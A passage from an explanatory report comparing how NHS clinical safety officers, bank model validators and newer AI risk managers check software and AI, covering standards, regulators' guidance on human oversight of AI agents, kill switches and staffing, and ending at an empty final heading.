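These incidents are good evidence that a lack of reported harm does not prove software safe. They are weaker evidence that safety cases help, because that would require showing that an officer following the standards would have found the faults. A hospital's officer could plausibly have tested where referrals went, but would have been much less likely to find a coding error inside a risk calculator, which was the manufacturer's job. Updates also weaken the council's argument, since a system that has run safely for ten years may have changed last month. This is a particular concern with AI tools, because their makers can replace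 the underlying model without changing anything on the screen.

The researchers also have a financial interest in the subject, which they disclose. Oskrochi works as a paid clinical safety officer, and his co-author Keith Grimes owns Curistica, a consultancy that sells clinical safety services. The main figures come from the NHS organisations, which had little reason to make their own compliance look worse than it was. The researchers' interest matters more for their recommendations, which include training more officers and giving them dedicated time.

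Other officers describe the same problems. Digital Health's *Digital clinical safety in the UK* (2025) summarises a 2024 survey by their council, in which officers complained of too little capacity, weak support from senior leaders and pressure to finish quickly, which can turn the work into box-ticking. Ben Jeeves, who chairs the council, called the 2025 results "alarming but not surprising" in Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. He expects the gap to remain unless the number of officers grows with the amount of technology. Officers are best placed to know how much of their work is left undone, though they would naturally favour having more officers.

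### Would a properly funded officer do better?

We cannot judge how a well-staffed role would perform from one with too few people and too little time. Supporters of dedicated roles can reasonably say that most NHS organisations have never tried a well-staffed one. They can also point to the 13 organisations that reported full assurance, though they don't know how good those organisations' safety cases are.

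Sceptics can reply that the shortage shows how employers respond when they are required to appoint an officer. The standards have required a named officer for more than 15 years, and hospitals have mostly added the title to someone's existing job. A hospital can see an officer's salary in its budget but can't see which patients she has protected, so when money is short it will tend to spend less on the role. An employer told to appoint an AI risk manager could also just add the title to an existing job.

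This objection is convincing where nobody checks the work. NHS organisations did not have to report how much of their software they had assured, and most of them probably faced no consequences for doing badly. The objection is less convincing against dedicated roles in general, because a regulator could inspect the work and penalise employers who neglect it. The researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers in England, to do this. They also want the standards included in the framework the NHS uses to judge its organisations' performance.

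To find out whether funding helps, researchers could compare trusts that have plenty of officer time for each technology with similar trusts that have little. They would need to count software-related incidents and judge the quality of a sample of safety cases, since a well-staffed office might only produce more documents. A good officer encourages staff to report problems, so her hospital could appear to have more of them. An independent review of patient records would therefore give a fairer comparison than counting reports.

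The researchers also recommend assessing products centrally and leaving local risks to each organisation, which would save officers' time. Suppose 100 trusts adopt the same scribe and each spends 10 days assessing it, for a total of 1,000 days. If a central team spent 20 days on the shared hazards and each trust needed only four days to assess risks specific to its own clinics and staff, the total would be 420 days. But a mistake by the central team would affect all 100 trusts, so local officers would still have to check whether its conclusions held for their patients.

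### AI scribes and unapproved tools

Doctors can start using an AI scribe before any clinical safety officer has heard of it. *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (Khozam, 2025) reports that NHS England told organisations in 2025 to stop using unregistered scribe tools. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) says that many clinicians had used digital tools without knowing their legal obligations. An officer cannot assess a tool she doesn't know about, so professional users need enough training to recognise when they have to ask her.

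Her assessment may be one of the few independent checks on such a tool. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, has confirmed that it does not currently treat some scribes as devices. These include tools meant only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The two NHS standards apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device.

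Khozam, a pharmacist who leads on electronic prescribing at a London trust, wants clinical teams to control which version of an AI tool is in use, keep an audit trail and be able to return to an earlier version. Suppose an update makes the scribe shorten drug instructions and leave out "once a week". A pharmacist who notices the problem could use these controls to trace it to the update and restore the old version that day. Without them, the hospital might have to switch the scribe off altogether, and staff might never learn which notes to correct.

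### What NHS England plans to change

NHS England defends the standards as a safety net. It says they have created a "mature digital clinical safety ecosystem" with thousands of trained officers, and have been instrumental in finding and reducing clinical risks. It does not estimate how much harm they have prevented. Its claim about training is compatible with the compliance figures, since a hospital can have several trained officers and give none of them enough time. Its claim that the system is mature is harder to accept, because organisations have documented assurance for fewer than a third of their technologies.

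Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. All the groups supported keeping the two standards mandatory and thought no existing standard could replace them. They also wanted stricter rules for high-risk software and more flexibility elsewhere. Many participants worked with the standards professionally and so may have had an interest in keeping them. But manufacturers and care providers bear the cost of complying, so their support is more persuasive than the officers'.

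The groups also agreed that the standards have serious gaps, including on AI governance, interactions between complex systems and monitoring after software goes into use. NHS England accepts that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. The standards date from when developers usually finished a system before delivering it, while many now update their products continuously. The groups thought the current means of enforcement were too weak and asked for clearer consequences when organisations fail to comply.

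Flashman, chief digital officer of Patient Safety Learning, agrees that NHS England should keep the standards but argues that organisations have reduced them to paperwork for procurement. He wants to involve patients in the process, link data on digital incidents to the national system for learning from patient safety events, and give officers "time, authority and protection". Officers need protection because delaying a popular or expensive project may damage their careers.

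A separate reform of AI regulation is further along. In September 2026, a national commission set up by the MHRA recommended dividing responsibility for medical AI between manufacturers, care providers, professionals and regulators. Contracts would state which risk controls each side must provide, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden once a tool is in use. The commission also proposed a toolbox to help hospitals judge whether they are ready for a particular AI product. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Hospitals will need people with the time and skill to carry out the recommendations, and clinical safety officers are an obvious choice for much of that work.

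The public consultation on the two standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England has promised a report on the responses, with its proposals for revising the standards, but had not published it by early December 2026. Hospitals are therefore still assessing new AI tools under the 2018 versions.

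## How banks use independent model validators

NHS clinical safety officers usually have other duties, but large banks employ full-time specialists, called model validators, to check statistical models that other people have built. Banks use these models to decide who gets a loan, which payments look fraudulent and how much money to set aside for losses. Validators work in model risk management, which means limiting the damage when a model is wrong or misused. This is probably the oldest large profession devoted to checking other people's models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models as early as 1997, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

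### What "effective challenge" requires

The Federal Reserve and the OCC set out the main principles for model validators in a 2011 supervisory letter, SR 11-7. Its central idea is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them corrected. These people must be competent, independent of those who build and use the model, and influential within the bank.

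A validator who lacks competence has to rely on the developers' account of how the model works. If her bonus depends on the model's launch, she has a reason to overlook its faults. If the head of lending can ignore her, even an excellent report may have no effect.

Validators are independent of the lending team, but they work for the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so validators' first concern is the bank's money. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals would have earned more by following the discriminatory AI than the fair one. A validator who looked only for financial losses would have had little reason to object to the discriminatory AI. Banks must also obey anti-discrimination law, but someone has to be responsible for testing models against it.

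### One credit model from inventory to withdrawal

Suppose a large bank builds a model that estimates how likely an applicant for a personal loan is to default within two years. The bank might handle it like this:

| Stage | What happens to the loan model |
|---|---|
| Inventory | The lending team records the model's purpose, owner, data and known limits |
| Risk ranking | The risk function ranks it "high" because it will influence $3 billion of loans a year |
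| Validation | Validators examine its design and data, and test its predictions |
| Approval with limits | The bank allows it for employed applicants who want up to $50,000, but not for the self-employed |
| Monitoring | Staff compare predicted and actual defaults every quarter |
| Withdrawal | The bank stops using the model when it no longer predicts well enough, and keeps the records |

The ranking depends on materiality, meaning the model's purpose and how much of the bank's business depends on it. A model that forecasts demand for staff parking might need only an inventory entry and an occasional check. For the loan model, validators would check whether the developers' assumptions make sense. If all the data came from years of low unemployment, for example, the model might underestimate defaults in a recession.

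The validators would also compare the model's predictions with what borrowers did. Suppose the model gave 10,000 borrowers a 4% chance each of default. The bank should expect about 400 defaults, and if borrowers defaulted independently, chance would usually keep the number between about 360 and 440. If 520 default, something is wrong, but not necessarily the model's design. A recession can push many borrowers into default at once, so the validators would look for such causes before recommending a new model.

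A loan officer who handled 100 of these loans would expect four defaults and see about five, a difference she couldn't distinguish from chance. Validators can detect the problem because they see thousands of results, but a two-year prediction takes two years to test fully. In the meantime, they can watch for early signs, such as more missed first payments or a change in the kind of people who apply.

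The bank may be able to keep using the model while it develops a replacement. It could add 1.2 percentage points to each prediction in this group, which would raise the average to the actual default rate of 5.2%. This correction, called an overlay, doesn't change how the model ranks borrowers, so the bank still needs a better model if the current one can no longer tell safe borrowers from risky ones.

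The loan officer still checks that the applicant's documents match the data, handles applicants outside the model's approved limits, and decides whether unusual circumstances justify an exception. She can also tell the validators when the model keeps misjudging a certain type of applicant. Validators can later check whether the people she approved against the model's advice repaid, but they have no repayment results for those she rejected.

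Banks often describe this division of work as the three lines. The first is the business, here the lending team, which builds or buys the model, uses it and is responsible for its risks. The second is the risk function, which includes the validators and challenges the business. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the whole arrangement works. Auditors might take a sample of models and check whether the lending team corrected the faults that validators found. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, they would not normally repeat the validation of the loan model.

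### The 2026 replacement for SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. Effective challenge remains part of the guidance and still depends on expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. However, the agencies now judge the quality of validation by the rigour of the review, regardless of how the bank structures its risk function. A bank could therefore organise its validators in several ways, as long as they can still challenge a model's developers.

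The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), it generally does not apply to smaller banks unless they have significant exposure to model risk. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers examiners may use when they inspect AI.

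SR 26-2 is not itself enforceable. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, so a validator can no longer win an argument with the head of lending by saying that the regulator will object. The agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners have begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In this respect, banks are still supervised more closely than the NHS organisations, whose compliance with mandatory safety standards nobody monitors centrally.

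The largest gap in SR 26-2 is its exclusion of generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by choosing and taking a series of actions. The guidance does cover a conventional machine-learning model that predicts defaults. The agencies excluded the newer types because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the exclusion for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. The agencies say banks' existing risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. This is reasonable for a bank with expert validators, but less helpful for one that has none.

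In April, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December. State attorneys general are pressing Congress for stricter action, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

The OCC published a framework for its own examiners in November. Following a presidential executive order, it calls AI "super intelligence", but the term includes the ordinary AI tools that banks already use. The OCC suggests stronger controls, more direct human oversight and more independent validation where a failure would do more harm. It warns that a simple rule-based agent with permission to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The rule-based agent would not normally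 count as a model under SR 26-2, which excludes software that only follows fixed rules.

Like SR 26-2, the OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says it is likely to give them some idea of what examiners will consider. The framework distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" control, in which a person approves an output before anyone uses it, from "human-on-the-loop" control, in which a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

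### Why regulators doubt approval of every output

Approving every output was already difficult when a model produced one score for each loan application. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete one task. If it has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each of 300 steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

A person who sees only the final result may miss an error in the middle, and checking all 300 steps could take longer than doing the task by hand.

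Banks and insurers raised this problem at three roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) held in late 2025. Several participants thought validators could not keep relying on the traditional method of understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole AI system can do. These firms have an interest in lighter checks, because reviewers cost money, but they were not asking for looser regulation in general. They supported the UK's existing principles on model risk (SS1/23), and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

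The Bank of England's AI Consortium, whose members come from finance, technology companies and universities, debated the same question in February. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members thought that human-in-the-loop control could come under strain as firms move agents from internal work to markets. One member suggested that errors may become difficult to detect as firms adopt more AI, and that firms may need to monitor a system's individual components in real time instead of its outputs. These are members' views, not the Bank's policy.

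The Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), was more direct in June. She said in *Agents of change* that regulators' frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She was discussing agents that trade in financial markets or shop and pay for consumers. She said only that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed", though Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, took the speech as a signal that the Bank saw a need for special AI regulation.

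In the same month, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation report with 12 sound practices for using AI. It does not intend them to become an international standard, and planned to publish a final version in October 2026. The FSB considers oversight meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It lists six common forms:

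| Form | What people do | Main level |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision, such as an insurance claim | Case |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in when necessary, such as when a chatbot's customer becomes frustrated | Case |
| Contestability | Reconsider a decision when a customer appeals | Case |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that monitors performance | System |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much the AI may do alone, and set its limits | System |
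| Kill switch | Stop the AI or restrict what it does | System |

The last column shows roughly how these forms fit the two levels of oversight. Only the first requires a person to approve everything, and the FSB still considers it suitable where accuracy matters more than speed. For agents that make payments, the FSB suggests human approval or two separate authorisations above a certain value. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, similarly concludes from the FSB's case studies that successful projects kept meaningful human oversight of material or customer-facing decisions. So regulators' doubts about having a person approve every action of an agent are not a reason to stop a loan officer from reviewing a large mortgage.

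The FSB also recommends investigating reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations without changes. Whether this is suspicious depends on how often the agent is wrong. If 1% of its recommendations are wrong, the chance that 500 in a row are all correct is less than 1%, so a reviewer who approved all 500 almost certainly missed an error. If only 0.1% are wrong, that chance is about 61%, and approving all 500 is only weak evidence that the reviewer missed an error. A bank could learn more by having someone else recheck a sample of the approved recommendations.

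### Making someone responsible for the whole process

The proposed alternative to having someone approve each output is to hold people responsible for how well the entire process works. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes this as the approach banks took to processes before they used generative AI.

Suppose a bank lets an agent handle customers' disputes over card payments. It makes one manager responsible for the results and gives her the power to change or stop the process. Before launch, her team tests the agent on old disputes with known outcomes. She lets it refund up to $200 without approval and sends larger claims to staff. Every week, her staff re-examine 300 randomly chosen disputes that the agent has closed. If the agent normally gets 2% wrong, they should find about six errors. If the rate rises to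 5%, they should find about 15, which would usually be enough to make her investigate.

This sample would reveal a general decline much sooner than staff who each saw a few disputes would notice it, but it would not protect every customer. If the agent closes 10,000 disputes a week and gets 2% wrong, about 200 customers receive a wrong decision. The sample includes only six of them, so the bank also needs an easy way for customers to appeal and a plan for finding similar cases after each error.

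*Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, published by The Asian Banker, describes an FSB case study of a bank that already works partly in this way. The bank's fraud system monitors more than 80 million signals a day. Checking each one for five seconds would take almost 14,000 people working eight-hour days. Instead, an AI agent proposes rules for detecting fraud, and fraud analysts approve each new rule before the bank uses it. Their judgement affects every payment that the rule covers.

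The agent helped create or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with the same period in 2025. This is encouraging, but the comparison cannot separate the agent's effect from the effects of other changes, and it does not show how many bad rules the analysts stopped.

A manager responsible for a process she cannot understand could become a moral crumple zone, like a radiologist who has no time to check her AI tool. This is a serious danger if the bank gives her only the title. She needs the power to limit the agent, a budget for testing and the support of people who understand the agent. The FSB also recommends that staff who did not design or develop the system monitor it after launch, which restores the independence that SR 11-7 required of validators.

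Stopping an agent can cause harm too. Some members of the AI Consortium warned that a kill switch could interrupt payments across the financial system. In the card dispute example, the manager would need either enough trained staff to take over the agent's work or a way to limit the agent to its safest tasks.

Using AI to monitor other AI reduces the work, but it can create shared blind spots. *Response to Consultation*, by the consultancy MSP Advisory, argues that the FSB overlooked the danger of banks' controls failing together. If many banks used the same AI model to check their agents, one fault in it could leave them all unprotected. Validators would therefore also have to test the monitoring system, ideally with errors they planted themselves.

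### Does validation prevent losses?

The FSB describes a large international bank that developed a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the existing model. Tests showed that it did not do so consistently and that its training data did not represent the data it would process in practice. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. The tests were clearly useful, but they took place during development, so the case does not show that independent validators would have found anything more. We also cannot know how much money the new model would have lost.

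Independent validation can fail. In January 2012, model reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new method of estimating how much a portfolio of credit derivatives could lose on a bad day. The method cut the estimate roughly in half and brought the traders back within their risk limit. The portfolio went on to lose about $6.2 billion that year, in what became known as the "London Whale" affair.

The bank's own task force reported in 2013 that the calculation relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one of them contained a basic error. The spreadsheet measured the change in a rate by dividing the difference between the old and new rates by their sum instead of their average. If a rate rises from 2 to 3, the difference is 1 and the average is 2.5, so the change should be 40%. Dividing by the sum, 5, gives 20%. The error halved every measured change, which made the market look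 calmer than it was.

The reviewers had a chance to find the model's error but approved the model. They knew that the process was manual and prone to mistakes, and the task force found evidence that they had hurried because the trading unit wanted a quick approval. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months, and the bank had competent, separate reviewers, but they apparently lacked the influence to make the traders wait. The faulty model did not make the trades, however, and the bank might have lost heavily even with a correct one.

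One bad approval is little evidence of how often validators succeed, because banks have no reason to publicise the losses that validators prevent. Researchers could measure the benefit by comparing model errors and losses at similar banks with stronger and weaker validation. The $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2 might help, because banks just above and just below it should otherwise be similar. But few banks are close to the threshold, and those below it may keep their validators anyway, so the comparison could easily miss a real benefit.

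### Do validators slow banks down too much?

Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables agreed that risk functions were cautious about AI and that this might delay new tools, but disagreed about whether they were too cautious. They suggested that the caution came from a shortage of people who understand AI and a desire to be able to prove full compliance to supervisors.

The best reply is that a delay can be much cheaper than a bad model. Let p be the chance that a model has a serious fault, c the chance that validation catches it, and L the loss if nobody does. Validation is worthwhile if:

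p × c × L > cost of validation and delay

Suppose a loan model would earn $50,000 a week, validation delays its launch by 12 weeks, and the validators' time costs $100,000. Including lost earnings, validation costs $700,000. If 5% of such models have a fault that would cost $40 million, and validators catch half of these faults, validation prevents $1 million in losses per model on average. For a tool that summarises internal meetings, where the worst likely loss is $200,000, the same review would prevent only $5,000 in losses on average and would be a waste of money.

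This supports the emphasis on materiality in SR 26-2, but banks can only guess p and c for new kinds of AI. A shortage of expertise makes validation less worthwhile, because inexperienced validators take longer and find fewer faults. Oliver Wyman (2025), a consultancy, held a roundtable with heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies, and reported gaps in their inventories, monitoring and validation of AI. A consultancy can profit from pointing out such gaps, but the participants were responsible for closing them. A bank with an incomplete inventory may spend months validating one AI tool while its staff use another that the validators don't know about.

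Members of the AI Consortium thought that smaller firms were more willing to adopt AI quickly and rely on outside suppliers, but might struggle to build the necessary skills and controls at the same pace. A supplier may also refuse to reveal a model's code or training data. Under SR 26-2, the bank should still learn what it can about the model's design and compare its predictions with actual results. When information is missing, the FSB suggests extra testing, closer human oversight or starting with less important uses, and accepts that a bank may have to reject the product.

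A bank can also avoid some of the delay by using a model before validation is complete. SR 26-2 allows this for urgent business needs if the bank considers the model's limitations, tells the people concerned and sets suitable controls. The bank in the loan example could let the model score only small loans, with a loan officer deciding each one, until the validators finish their tests.

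## What AI risk managers do and who employs them

Hospitals, public agencies and companies outside banking have begun to hire specialists who check AI across a whole organisation, much as validators check a bank's models. Few have the title "AI risk manager". Employers more often call the work AI governance, meaning the rules, people and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI.

Job adverts show what these employers want, though not what the people they hire end up doing. In May 2026, a New York hospital group advertised for an AI governance analyst. NYU Langone's *Analyst II* divides the job into four parts:

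| Part of the job | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Registering proposed uses of AI and guiding staff through the review | 40% |
| Preparing documents for committees and communicating their decisions | 20% |
| Helping to build dashboards, templates and other tools | 20% |
| Supporting tests, monitoring and annual reviews | 20% |

In a 40-hour week, the analyst would spend 16 hours on new proposals and eight on supporting tests and monitoring. Other staff may do more of the monitoring, but this job mostly involves getting AI tools approved.

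An unnamed Texas state agency wanted more senior people. Allied Consultants' *AI Risk Officer* (2026), a staffing firm's advert, offers two posts there. The agency's work includes permits, inspections and enforcement, and the officers would set its AI policy, advise its leaders and make sure that AI does not lead to unfair decisions. The contract is for 352 hours, or 44 working days, over two months. That may be enough to draft a policy, but the officers could hardly watch for drift unless the agency extended their contracts.

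The Texas advert also requires five years' experience leading or co-chairing a council that approves AI projects. Few organisations had such a council in 2021, so requirements like this may make qualified people seem scarcer than they are.

Clifford Chance's *Head of AI and Technology Risk* describes an independent adviser in the international law firm's risk department who reports regularly to its executive risk committee. The adviser has to understand lawyers' duties as well as AI, because a lawyer who pastes a client's documents into the wrong chatbot could breach confidentiality.

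### From inventory to incident report

The work starts with an inventory. The duties in True's *Expert, Responsible AI* (2026), an advert from a Thai telecommunications company, include keeping a list of all the company's AI systems and models. Clifford Chance also wants to detect "shadow AI", the AI tools staff use without approval. An inventory is more useful if it shows who is responsible for each tool. Houlihan recommends linking every use of AI to an owner, a risk assessment and the evidence for approving it in *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*.

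The next step is to assess the tool's risks before anyone uses it. True's expert defines risk classes and sets up the approval process. For a head CT tool, the assessment would cover how often the tool is wrong, whom its errors could harm and who would notice those errors.

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, from IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, describes how the payments company Mastercard reviews its AI projects. A small central team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists screens the projects and concentrates on those that use personal information or could affect people. The team brings in other experts as needed, such as an intellectual property lawyer, and sends anything potentially high-risk to a council of senior leaders.

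Many tools come from outside suppliers, so the AI risk manager also has to question those suppliers. Tampa General Hospital's *AI Governance Engineer* role includes technical checks of external and internal systems. For the head CT tool, the engineer might ask which scanners the supplier tested it on, how many small bleeds it missed, and whether the supplier will warn the hospital before changing the model.

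Employers organise monitoring differently. Tampa General's engineer sets up monitoring and audits after a tool goes into use. Mayo Clinic's *Director* describes someone who builds the inventory, dashboards and detection tools for a large American hospital group and defines what its staff must monitor, while the product and IT teams do the daily monitoring. This lets one office cover many tools, but only works if those teams report bad results about their own products.

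When something goes wrong, the AI risk manager coordinates the response. At Clifford Chance, this includes working out whether the firm has to tell a regulator or a client. The Texas officers would set up procedures for reporting problems to senior staff and correcting them.

### Who can switch a tool off

None of the adverts described so far explicitly gives the employee the power to suspend a tool. A committee may hold that power, or an internal policy may give it to the employee. But an applicant can't tell from the advert whether she could stop a dangerous system or only report it.

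A risk officer's power to suspend a tool matters most when the tool makes many decisions. Suppose a tool screens 400 permit applications a day, and an update makes it wrongly reject an extra 5% of them, or 20 a day. If the officer notices on the first day and can suspend the tool, about 20 extra applicants are wrongly rejected. If she has to wait ten working days for a council to meet, about 200 are.

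In *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), Adobe's head of AI governance writes that companies have built registries, dashboards and risk councils, but that the hard part is deciding who has the authority to stop a model. Duffus and May (2026) argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that few banks could say who has that authority.

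ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 professionals in 2026. According to Intelligibberish's blog post about the poll, *56% of Security Pros Can't Kill Their AI Systems* (2026), most organisations don't know how fast they could shut down AI after a security incident, and one in five don't know who would be responsible if AI caused harm. The title exaggerates, because someone who doesn't know how long a shutdown would take may still be able to carry one out. But not knowing could delay the response to an emergency by hours.

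### How the job differs from similar ones

Three other jobs overlap with this one. The table shows what each person might do about the head CT tool.

| Job | Main question | Task for the head CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk manager | What harm could the AI do, and how can we limit it? | Arrange tests and monitoring, and respond to errors |
| Data protection officer | Do we handle personal data lawfully? | Check whether the supplier may keep patients' scans |
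| Chief AI officer | Where should we use AI, and is it worth the cost? | Decide whether the tool fits the hospital's plans |
| Internal auditor | Do our controls work as managers believe? | Check that staff did the monitoring and acted on the results |

A tool can comply with data protection law and still miss bleeds, so a data protection officer's approval is not enough. An auditor should not set up the monitoring, because she would later have to judge her own work.

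Employers often combine these jobs. At Royal Devon University Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust, the *Senior Information Governance Specialist (AI lead)*, a job advertised in January 2026, works in the data protection officer's team and may deputise for the officer. This gives AI work a place in an established department, but adds it to a job that already includes general data protection work and managing other staff.

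AI risk managers may have less protection than data protection officers. Under EU and UK law, an employer must not tell a data protection officer how to carry out her tasks or dismiss her for performing them. No such rule covers AI risk managers in general, although one who delays a popular project may need that protection just as much.

Dover Park Hospice in Singapore gives one person, its *AI Enablement and Governance Manager*, the job of both promoting AI and controlling its risks. The manager would find new uses for AI, run pilots and report the time they save, and would also assess the risks and coordinate investigations of unsafe behaviour. If a tool saved many hours but occasionally gave dangerous advice, the manager would have to criticise a project they had championed. Banks keep validators independent of developers to avoid this conflict. A hospice may not be able to afford two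 people, but it could at least let a senior clinician decide whether a tool stays in use.

### How many organisations have such staff

The IAPP's report has some of the most detailed figures on the profession, although its survey dates from spring 2024. More than 670 people from 45 countries and territories responded. Most of their organisations (77%) were working on AI governance, and 39% had a committee that dealt with AI, either alone or alongside other topics.

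The 77% of organisations working on AI governance did not necessarily employ an AI risk manager. Some may only have had a privacy lawyer who spent an afternoon a week on it. About half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. The 77% figure is probably also too high, because people who answer an IAPP survey are likely to have an interest in governance, and only 20% of respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue below $100 million. But the share may have grown since 2024.

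Only 10 of 671 organisations expected to need no additional staff for AI governance in the next year. The organisations expected to need 9.8 people on average, but a few very large ones raised this figure, and about 80% expected to need ten or fewer. Yet only 8% were recruiting AI governance professionals at the time. Many of the others were presumably planning to give the work to existing staff, or had no money to hire.

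Money seems to be a large part of the problem: 64% of respondents considered their AI governance budget too small, and 18% considered it sufficient. The share who named a shortage of qualified AI professionals is 23.5% in the report's summary and 31% in its detailed results. Both figures are lower than the 49% who named a poor understanding of AI and the 49% who named a poor understanding of the organisation's obligations.

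The extra work often goes to privacy teams, which have been shrinking. ISACA (2026) reports that the median privacy team fell from eight people in 2025 to five in 2026, and 47% of respondents said their technical privacy roles were understaffed. A hospital that assigns AI oversight to its privacy team may therefore give the team a demanding role without enough time for it, as happened with NHS clinical safety officers.

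Practitioners have not yet agreed on who belongs to the profession. In *AI Governance Skills Framework*, an article the IAPP published in September 2026, Casovan distinguishes the executives who are accountable for AI from the professionals who do the daily work, and asks whether every organisation needs an AI governance manager.

### Pay and certificates

Advertised pay varies widely, partly because the jobs differ so much.

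| Employer | Advertised pay | Experience or knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| NYU Langone | $70,482 to $106,180 a year | At least one year in data work |
| Tampa General Hospital | At least $140,878 a year | Three to six years in AI validation, technical risk or governance |
| Royal Devon | £47,810 to £54,710 a year | Data protection and AI |
| Dover Park Hospice | 6,120 to 7,330 Singapore dollars a month | Three to five years in AI, technology governance or a related area |

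Tampa General also requires a professional certificate. The IAPP introduced its certificate for AI governance professionals, the AIGP, in April 2024, according to Open Exam Prep's *The AIGP Is the First Real AI Governance Credential*. The exam covers AI basics and risks, relevant laws and standards, and how to govern the development and use of AI. ISACA offers advanced AI certificates for experienced auditors and security managers. The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), best known in finance, tests candidates on machine-learning methods, AI risks, ethics, and the governance of data and models.

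These multiple-choice exams can test whether someone knows what drift is, but not whether they would notice it in a hospital's records or persuade a department head to stop using a tool. Tampa General also accepts general certificates in IT auditing and privacy technology, so an applicant could meet this requirement without passing an exam that is mainly about AI.

There seems to be no study of whether certificate holders oversee AI better than other people. Certificate holders tend to earn more, according to the *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, a summary of the IAPP's pay survey by the software vendor Captain Compliance. But larger organisations also pay more, and they may be more likely to hire certified staff or pay for their exams. Researchers could test the certificates by giving holders and equally experienced colleagues without certificates the same records from 20 AI systems,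 some with hidden faults, and comparing how many faults each group found and how many false alarms it raised.

### Where the law requires someone to manage AI risk

A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to have a chief AI officer. The officer both promotes the use of AI and manages its risks, the same combination as at the Singapore hospice. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must test the AI beforehand, assess its effects, monitor it, and stop using it if it does not meet the requirements. The chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements.

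When a rule requires an agency to stop using a system, the agency still has to decide which employee can stop it. The Nextgov commentary *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* (2026) argues that agencies should decide before deployment who may pause, override or suspend a system. The rules also change quickly. In its advert, NYU Langone asks for familiarity with M-24-10, a federal memorandum that M-25-21 had replaced more than a year earlier.

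South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets rules for companies that offer high-impact AI, such as systems for medical care, hiring or lending. These companies must have a risk management plan, ensure that people supervise the AI, and document their safety measures. The law doesn't require a particular job for this work, so companies can decide who does it, much as deployers can under Article 26 of the EU AI Act.

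The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is more specific about how to divide the work. The European Commission's report of October 2026 on the code names four risk responsibilities. In simplified form:

- Risk ownership means managing the risks of the activities one runs.
- Risk support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and checking how they manage the risks.
- Risk assurance means checking independently whether the whole process is adequate.
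- Risk oversight means supervising that process from the top of the company.

The arrangement resembles the three lines in banks, with senior oversight added. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which would address a common complaint among NHS safety officers. But the code applies to companies that develop the models, not to the hospitals and employers that use them. A hospital could still copy the arrangement, though it would probably need a much smaller version.

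The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with two central teams. If several departments used the same faulty tool, these teams could notice the pattern before any one department did.

### The case for the role, and who makes it

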